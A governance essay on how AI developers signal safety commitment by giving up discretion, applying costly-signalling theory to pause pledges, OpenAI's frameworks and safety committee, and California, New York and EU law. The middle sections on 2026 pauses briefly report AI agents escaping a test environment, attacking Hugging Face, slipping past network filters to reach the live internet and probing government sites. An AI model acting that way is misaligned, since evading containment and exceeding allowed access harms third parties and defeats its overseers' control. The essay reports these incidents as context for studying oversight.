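# Surrendering Discretion as a Signal of AI Developers' Commitment to Safety

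## Why giving up a later choice can show what a promise cannot

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful exist, and each still makes most of the safety decisions about its own models, including how hard to test for dangerous abilities, how to interpret the results, and whether to release the model. Governments have begun to take part in some of these decisions.

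Most of these companies have promised to use that judgment well. They have signed pledges to governments, and many have published a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These promises leave the company its discretion, meaning its freedom to decide later as it sees fit. Some developers have gone further and given up part of that freedom. A surrender of discretion gives someone else power over a later decision, or leaves the company worse off if it later changes its mind. A company can accept a duty that a court will enforce, give a committee the power to halt a release, let government testers or outside evaluators examine a model before launch, or free its employees to criticise the company in public.

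Such acts limit what the company can do later, and accepting the limit may give outsiders evidence about what kind of company it is. The theory behind this is older than the AI industry and comes mostly from work on bargaining, military crises and public debt.

### The outsider's problem

Suppose a careful developer would hold back a dangerous model even at great loss to itself, while a careless one would release it. Both want customers, recruits and regulators to believe they are careful. A promise is easy to write, so both publish the same one, and readers cannot tell from it which developer is careful.

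Something close to this happened with the eight commitments that sixteen companies each made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each company had kept them. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%.

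Those figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The average was lowest, at 17%, for the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights would have the model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on this measure. Some of them may have had poor security, while others may have had good security and been sensibly reluctant to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have kept its word without publishing any proof. Only one of the eight undertakings required public reporting, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor the rest. An outsider therefore can't tell from a company's signature, or from its later silence, whether it kept its word.

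Companies can also change their promises after making them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists unilateral revision as a weakness of voluntary commitments, as when Anthropic revised its safety framework. AI Lab Watch, which keeps a public list of AI companies' commitments, has urged the companies to distinguish their plans for various situations from binding commitments. The distinction matters because a company can change a plan without breaking a commitment.

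An outsider needs a credible signal, meaning an act that a careful developer finds worth doing and a careless one does not. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the act behind it. A published promise is about as fakeable as a signal can be, since a developer can publish one without keeping it.

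### Promises, sunk costs and tied hands

The classic account of such a signal, Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), uses the example of a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't convince the seller, because every buyer says it. Instead, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his claim true, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it. Schelling described the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

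The buyer limits his own choices to put pressure on the seller. A developer that limits its own choices wants to reassure people, which is closer to what Schelling called a promise. His example is the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list alongside a corporation's right to sue. Nobody wants to be sued, but being open to lawsuits gives a company the power to make a promise. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or to do business with anyone it might damage, because they could not rely on its word.

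Forty years later the political scientist James Fearon sorted costly signals into two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A state sinks costs when it pays for something up front, such as mobilising troops, and can't recover the money whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later only if it fails to follow through, typically because its own public would punish the leader. In Fearon's formal model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though doing so raises the risk of war.

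Money that a frontier developer spends on a safety research team is a sunk cost. The spending may do good, but it leaves the company as free as before to release whatever it likes. This is a serious weakness when there is much to gain from deception. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows this for a related case, in which a state tries to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state gains more from lulling its rivals than a restrained one does, so it will pay any sunk cost that the restrained state pays. The same reasoning applies to companies, though with less at stake. A careless developer that expects large profits from being trusted can also afford a good safety team.

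A bare promise already ties a company's hands a little if customers or staff would punish it for breaking its word. For this reason CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted public commitments to test AI models as tied hands when it applied this theory to AI in 2023. A promise therefore differs from a real limit only in degree, depending on how much the company would lose by breaking it and who would impose that loss. Small losses seem to count for little. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which low-cost signals were no more believable than free ones when they relied on sunk costs or tied hands, and credibility rose only when the cost was high. The paper also describes two other kinds of signal. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word,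 as a company would with a refundable deposit. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low.

Fearon's no-bluffing result does not always hold outside the pure cases. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* shows formally that bluffing can occur when a single act, such as mobilising an army, both uses up resources now and changes the sender's later incentives. Most things AI developers do combine these two effects. Setting up an oversight board takes money and management time today and may constrain the company later, but the visible expense does not prove that it will.

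### Honest promises also fail

A careless developer can imitate a careful one, but a careful developer also has a problem of its own, which economists call time inconsistency. The plan that is best to announce in advance is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees to protect them. But people know that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the sensible choice. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. The government makes the best decision available at each point and still ends up with an outcome it did not want, even though it is not "stupid or evil", in the paper's phrase. Kydland and Prescott proposed replacing discretion with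 rules that are simple enough for any departure to be obvious and slow enough to change that nobody can drop them as soon as they become inconvenient. One possibility they suggested was a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect.

A developer may be sincere when it promises to hold back a dangerous model. But by the time the test results come in, it may have spent billions of dollars on training, and a competitor may be about to launch. Releasing the model with a few extra precautions can then look responsible, even to people who are as responsible as they were when they made the promise. Outsiders who can foresee this will discount the promise from the start, even if they like the people who made it. Spending more on safety does not help with this problem, but limiting the developer's later choice does, because the limit applies when the developer is tempted to release the model.

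### The English Crown and its creditors

The best-known historical case of someone gaining power by losing discretion is the English monarchy after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) starts with the Crown's dismal record as a borrower. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After a year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. His son Charles I cut the rate to 8% on his own authority and repaid nothing until 1628. Judges who ruled against the Crown lost their posts.

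A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this concern for reputation fails when it matters most. A ruler fighting an expensive war for survival cares little about his credit in ten years' time, so the gain from defaulting today outweighs the harm to it. The same worry applies to a developer that believes it will lose everything if a rival gets ahead.

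After 1688 the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans without the consent of Parliament, which represented the people who had lent the money. Parliament also gained the right to audit government spending, and judges now held office during good behaviour rather than at the king's pleasure. The Crown had fewer powers than before, but it could borrow far more. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during a war with France that the borrowing helped England to fight. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

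Historians dispute parts of this. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) reviews critics who find no sharp break in interest rates or in the protection of property around 1688. North and Weingast's own figures partly support the critics on rates. The first big loans came five years after the Revolution and still carried 14% interest, and rates took four decades to fall to 3%. If the new arrangement was what persuaded lenders, they apparently wanted to see it work before they charged rates that treated it as safe.

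Cox nevertheless defends 1688 as a turning point, arguing that it left the Crown dependent on revenue that Parliament had to keep renewing. Earlier kings had received the customs duties for life. Parliament granted them to William for six months, then for another six, then for a year. By Cox's estimate, the revenue that Parliament could cut off by doing nothing was worth about 7% of the Crown's annual income under James II and 69% under William and Mary. Because the king had to keep asking for money, Parliament could restrain him without first catching him in a breach and then finding the courage to punish him.

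The case is of limited use for understanding signals because the Crown did not accept the new institutions voluntarily. They were, in North and Weingast's words, "forced, often violently, upon the Crown". Lenders learned little about William's character from his acceptance of them, and they did not need to, since they were trusting Parliament's veto. A limit can restrain whoever accepts it, which is commitment, and it can reveal something about them, which is signalling. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars of international relations often confused the two until Fearon separated them. They are easy to confuse when discussing AI developers as well.

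### A simple model

A small calculation shows when accepting a limit reveals something. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer considers giving an outside body the power to block a dangerous release. Four quantities matter:

- *B* is the benefit to the developer of being trusted.
- *p* is the chance that the limit ever bites, meaning that it forbids something the developer would otherwise do.
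- *L* is the loss from obeying the limit when it bites.
- *k* is the cost of escaping the limit instead of obeying it.

When the limit bites, the developer will either obey or escape, whichever is cheaper. The expected cost of accepting the limit is therefore

p × min(L, k),

where min(L, k) stands for the smaller of the two. The developer accepts if this expected cost is less than B.

Suppose B is $2 billion and p is 0.2. For the careless developer, L is $20 billion, because obeying means giving up a very profitable release. For the careful developer, L is only $1 billion, because it would have held back most dangerous models anyway and loses only when the outside body is slow or overcautious.

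| Case | Careless developer's expected cost | Careful developer's expected cost | Who accepts (B = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, no escape | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Only the careful developer |
| p = 0.2, escape costs k = 3 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | Both |
| p = 0.05, no escape | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | Both |

When a developer cannot escape the limit and the limit has a real chance of applying, an outsider can tell the two companies apart by whether they accept it. This no longer works if escaping would involve only a small loss, or if the limit will probably never apply. With these numbers and no possible escape, the careless developer stays away only if p is above 0.1. If escape is possible and p is 0.2, it stays away only if escaping would lose it more than 10.

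An easy escape is a worse failure than a limit that rarely matters. If p is 0.05 and there is no way out, accepting the limit doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, but the limit still protects the public in the one case in twenty where it constrains the developer. If escaping means a loss of 3, a careless developer accepts the loss and releases the model, so the public loses that protection.

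When escaping the limit costs little, a careless developer's expected cost of accepting it also doesn't grow with the profit at stake. If the forbidden release becomes ten times as profitable, the developer's L rises from 20 to 200, but its expected cost of accepting the limit stays at 0.6 because it never intended to obey. Patell and Guest raise the equivalent problem for states, where a penalty that looks large today may look trivial compared with what powerful AI makes available later.

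Among other simplifications, the model gives both developers the same p, though a careless developer would presumably run into the limit more often. It also ignores that a developer usually knows better than outsiders how likely that is. And it overstates how strongly refusal indicates carelessness. If a careful developer expects the outside body to be incompetent and puts its own L at 15, its expected loss is 3 and it refuses. Refusing one particular limit is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and the evidence gets stronger only if the developer also refuses better-designed limits.

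### Four questions to ask of any limit

The quantities in the model are hard to measure for a real company, but each points to something an outsider can look into.

1. *Who holds the power?* The model takes for granted that someone will actually impose the loss L. A veto holder, meaning a person or body with formal power to delay or block the developer's decision, may lack the information or the will to use it, and then has a right to decide without effective control. The holder may also have a price. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could seek out the third party to the bet and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. His answer was to make the bet with many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much.

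2. *What triggers it?* The trigger determines p. Schelling advised attaching a commitment to visible acts with clearly defined limits, even somewhat arbitrary ones, because a vague limit invites both sides to agree that nobody has crossed it. A duty to pause when a model reaches a stated score on a stated test is harder to argue away than a duty to pause when risks become unacceptable. It may also miss dangers that the test does not cover.

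3. *Who can take it back, and at what cost?* This is k. An escape route is any way of avoiding a commitment's effect without openly breaking it: amending the text, overriding the veto holder, defining a key term narrowly, concealing the relevant facts. A company that can amend a limit by a vote of its own board has a low k unless something makes that vote expensive. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay is a way of raising k without making a rule permanent.

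4. *Would outsiders learn that it was used?* They would also need to learn if the developer dodged it. If exposure would cost a developer 30 in lawsuits and lost trust, but outsiders have only one chance in ten of finding out, the expected cost of escape is 3, and a limit that looked severe is back in the middle row of the table. Schelling's example was the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan. In 1950 it announced that European countries with sound policies would receive more aid and the others less. It had not fixed the amounts they would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and the plan was hard to believe.

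### What acceptance cannot show

Even a perfect signal in this model would show only that the developer expected to lose little by obeying, not that its models are safe. A company can sincerely welcome a veto over dangerous releases and still be bad at identifying them, so its competence needs separate evidence. If the veto depends on the company's own tests and those tests miss the danger, the veto won't stop the release, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

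Accepting a limit also fails to prove sincerity, but for a different reason. The benefit B includes whatever the developer gets for accepting, and someone with leverage over the company can make that very large. An investor may insist on a limit, or a regulator may require one before approving a deal the company badly wants. If B rises from 2 to 5 in the first row of the table, the careless developer accepts too, at an expected cost of 4, even though it has no way out of the limit and deceives no one. Outsiders should therefore treat a limit as stronger evidence of sincerity when a company adopted it without pressure than when it accepted the same limit as a condition, even though the protection may be identical.

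Companies also change as managers leave, investors arrive, and people who meant what they said change their minds when more money is at stake. Patell and Guest call this a type shift and show that it can undo a signal that was accurate when sent. In the model, an escape cost of 12 is enough to keep a careless developer from accepting the limit, because 0.2 × 12 is 2.4 and the benefit is only 2. But if a careful developer accepts the same limit and turns careless three years later, it will escape when the limit applies, because obeying would mean a loss of 20 and escaping costs only 12. The escape cost would have to exceed 20 to hold a developer that has turned careless.

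## From a company's own safety policy to a legal duty

A developer that publishes a safety framework keeps nearly all of its discretion, because it can rewrite the document later. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have attached legal duties to these documents, so a company can now be penalized for ignoring a policy it was largely free to write as it liked.

### How a framework works, and who can change it

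OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It describes two levels for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model at the High level could, for instance, run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while one at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance.

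Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores the company set in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which decides whether the model has reached a risk threshold and whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development.

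The panel only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision on each release and may decide without the panel. The same process applies to changes to the framework. The board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside OpenAI has a say. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the equivalent policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects most of the company's directors.

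OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a threshold, so a test score alone doesn't settle the question. It has a decent reason for this, since a model can do well on a flawed test or badly on one that would be easy with better tools. But a developer under pressure can use the same discretion to dismiss a worrying result.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to adopt one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In Anthropic's original wording,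 quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

That commitment lasted 29 months. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety policy without it. Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed it would no longer abide by the commitment. Anthropic blamed heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

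Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with duties to explain itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for a public roadmap of safety work, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of such reports. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a summary of reporting by *Time* magazine, gives the interval between risk reports as three to six months. The policy's remaining commitments about competitors are in an appendix. Even if Anthropic reports that it considers a model risky, the policy no longer commits the company to pause for that reason alone.

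Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised. It had always described the policy as one it would revise, and it followed its own procedure and announced the result, calling the policy "voluntary" (Anthropic, 2026). But a company has not bound itself to pause if it may delete that commitment just when pausing becomes expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

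A more charitable reading is that Anthropic's leaders thought the clause might apply and preferred amending it to breaking it. A developer that never expected to obey the clause could have left it in place and looked responsible until it applied, whereas Anthropic accepted the criticism in advance. That is modest evidence of honesty, though the public still lost the protection.

The policy has kept changing. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Many such revisions may be small or may be improvements, but anyone relying on a particular sentence has to check that it is still in the current version.

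### OpenAI's framework meets a Critical model

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, as a result, the company would no longer test models for the risk of mass manipulation before release. OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

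In the new version's strictest sentence, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet written that standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Since OpenAI would write the standard itself, it controlled the condition for ending the halt.

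On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its development for two weeks. It also said that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting its safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that level, and this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

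The order of events makes it hard to say that OpenAI was following a rule. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's change from nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation, notes that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and described the safeguards it would use. OpenAI had therefore paused part of its work before it formally reached that conclusion, and restarted its largest run before it rewrote the April 2025 framework that was supposed to set the standard. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards as it needed them. A fair reply is that OpenAI did slow down on a suspicion, before the evidence was complete.

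### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI soon paused work again. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, which the incident disproved. The company stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

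Eleven days without training sets a company back when its rivals are still training. OpenAI has said the decision to pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 noted in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers kept running. OpenAI therefore kept its income from existing models while losing time on future ones.

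OpenAI's pause in training its latest models was a sunk cost in Fearon's terms. OpenAI decided when to stop, what would count as fixed, and when to start again, and no outsider could have made the pause longer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place.

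Even a careless developer might have stopped in OpenAI's position. OpenAI's agents had broken into its own internal systems during the July incident, so containment was partly self-protection, and lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down. But pausing every run went further than this episode strictly required, which is evidence that OpenAI was cautious, at least in September 2026. It regarded the escape as less serious than earlier ones, its monitors had raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and it could have repaired the filter and continued the other runs.

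In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic had paused despite deleting its promise to do so, and the company that still had such a promise had also paused, so in this small sample the promise predicted very little about whether a company would pause.

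On 28 September OpenAI proposed going further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was writing a framework to codify this. By November it had introduced such documents for its own training. They may well improve its decisions, but OpenAI can amend the rule requiring them too.

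### What California's law adds

When seven AI companies made their first voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* described it as unclear how forceful such commitments would be without legislation. California later passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

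Developers must write, publish, put into practice and comply with a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside assessors and handles dangers from models used only internally. A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

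The Act lets the company decide what to answer, and doesn't prescribe a threshold or require a pause. A developer that promises to halt at a certain point must do so, but one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can meet its duty without halting.

A company can also change its safety framework. The Act obliges it to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This helpfully ends silent revision. But the deadline runs from the change, so a company could apparently weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish its justification three weeks later. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new rules take effect to prevent this kind of convenient timing.

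Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and depend on how serious it is. That cap is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for a leading developer. *Fortune* reported in November, from Anthropic's securities filing, that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

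In the earlier model, which used invented numbers, escaping a limit cost $3 billion, and only a cost above $10 billion would have kept a careless developer from accepting the limit. One maximum penalty adds $1 million, which raises the cost to $3.001 billion. Reaching $10 billion would take 7,000 violations, each with the maximum penalty.

A large company could easily pay the fine, so the risk of exposure is probably the stronger deterrent. A lawsuit by the state would expose internal documents, alarm customers and give the company's critics an official finding to cite. Two other provisions of the Act raise the chance of exposure. One protects employees who report certain dangers, which makes the attorney general more likely to hear of a violation. The other forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its own framework,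 with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### New York, Brussels and the law on deception

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the legislature's original bill.

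The European rules carry larger fines. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter commits them to write a safety framework, follow it, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

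The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the European market. For a company with an annual turnover of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter turnover, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. In the earlier model, that would raise the cost of escaping the commitment from $3 billion to $5 billion. The careless developer would still sign, but its expected cost would be $1 billion, half the $2 billion benefit.

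Older laws against deception apply to promises in any document, even one never filed with a regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that mislead consumers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and breaking the order is expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. Investors can also sue over false statements that affected the price of a security. This matters more for Anthropic now that it has filed to sell shares to the public, because buyers who sue a company over a material error in its registration statement generally don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them.

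Deception law is limited here because it punishes lies, and a broken pledge may have been sincere when it was made. A company that honestly intended to pause in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026 has usually deceived nobody. Courts also tend to treat statements such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to make its next policy vaguer.

The state laws can also change. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) called for a national framework built on them. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, criticised it for overriding significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A national law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced, but a developer that helps to write it still has some influence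 over a limit it supposedly no longer controls.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned a single row of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to apply safeguards that its framework required.

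The Preparedness Framework uses a table to describe each risk in one column and list the required safeguards in the next. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment (the model itself pursuing harmful aims) before large-scale use inside OpenAI, with no further condition. The risk column, however, describes models that could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone over long periods.

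OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second on the evidence OpenAI had. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The plain reading favours the complaint, because the condition appears only in the description of the risk, not in the requirement. But ten months before SB 53's first test, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already listed this requirement with the word "probably", so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to escape the charge.

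No enforcement action has become public. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain still wrote only that "some have claimed" a violation. The attorney general may have found the allegation weak, or may have judged an unclear sentence a poor basis for the first case under a new law. Outsiders can't tell which. But the law did require OpenAI to explain why its reading of the columns in its own table was lawful, whereas before 2026 such a dispute would have been left to bloggers.

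### One company, two frameworks

Three months after that complaint, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect.

The two descriptions of the most dangerous level are nearly identical. What the company undertakes to do differs a good deal.

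| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the most dangerous level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to halt development; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents, and Critical models during development | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
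| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models; assesses thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations; OpenAI refers readers to the older document for detail |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident |
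| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework | Included, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Changes to the text | The chief executive decides after a recommendation; no deadline for publication | The legal department runs the process; material changes go to board level, with published reasons within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The comparison supports this for the clauses on the halt and on internal models, which matter most. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a framework that mostly covers models already on sale would have barely applied to how OpenAI tested them.

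The criticism goes a little too far on outside testing. The older clause uses the word "will", but OpenAI decides whether a release "warrants" such testing, so the change of verb weakened the commitment less than it suggests. The newer framework is also broader in places. The law's lower threshold for catastrophe added accidents far smaller than those OpenAI had chosen to plan for, and the European code restored the risk of manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. The rule on publishing changes is also an improvement.

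OpenAI (2026) said on publication that the new document meets the "baseline" of what the laws require, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. This division is coherent, but it means that the promise to halt development is now in the document that SB 53 does not oblige OpenAI to follow. If OpenAI broke that promise, the attorney general could no longer base a case simply on a breach of the legal framework and would need other grounds, such as a misleading statement about how the company manages risk.

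The full European framework, which OpenAI gives to regulators, may contain more, but the public sees only a summary. Regulators may therefore hold the company to terms that other outsiders cannot read.

Anthropic did the same thing earlier. Calvin accuses it of being the first company to write, alongside its main policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models used internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both that framework and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Flexibility is reasonable to want when the science is changing every few months, but a company gives it up when it makes a binding commitment.

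### More credible, or only shorter

Given a choice of what to place under legal enforcement, both companies wrote a separate and narrower text. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own rules but lets it choose most of them, so companies have an incentive to promise less. The two cases don't prove that the law had this effect, because neither company deleted its voluntary policy in order to comply, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pause.

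Even a careful developer that wants to keep a strict rule may worry about a lawsuit over an imprecise sentence, like the one behind the Midas Project's complaint. Leaving the halt clause out of the legal document is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. It is somewhat stronger evidence that the company wants to remain free to decide whether to halt when the question arises, because a fine worth eight minutes of revenue is probably too small to explain the omission.

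Putting a halt clause into the enforceable text would be a poor signal of a developer's commitment to safety under California's penalties, because a careless company could copy the clause and pay the fine for breaking it. The European fines make the signal better, but a developer expecting a very profitable release could still afford to fake it.

Legal force has made the pledges more credible in a limited way. An outsider can now rely on a large developer to have a framework, publish changes to it, and face some risk if it lies about following it. But OpenAI's enforceable pledge on when to stop building a dangerous model is shorter than its voluntary one. A legislature could prevent that by setting the minimum content itself, but if it chose a bad test, the law would be hard to change. It could also leave the content to the companies and require them to announce any weakening some months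 before relying on it, which would at least stop a developer from rewriting the rule the week it wants to release a model.

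## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves each release decision to the chief executive, whom the board can overrule. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, can also require safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI has promised two states that the committee will keep this power, so the company can't remove it as easily as it can rewrite the framework. The SSC is the closest thing OpenAI has to a veto holder, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

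### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024, two weeks after two leaders of the company's long-term safety research left. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on it. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and then make recommendations to the full board, so it had little power to restrain Altman.

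In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The board recorded the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published.

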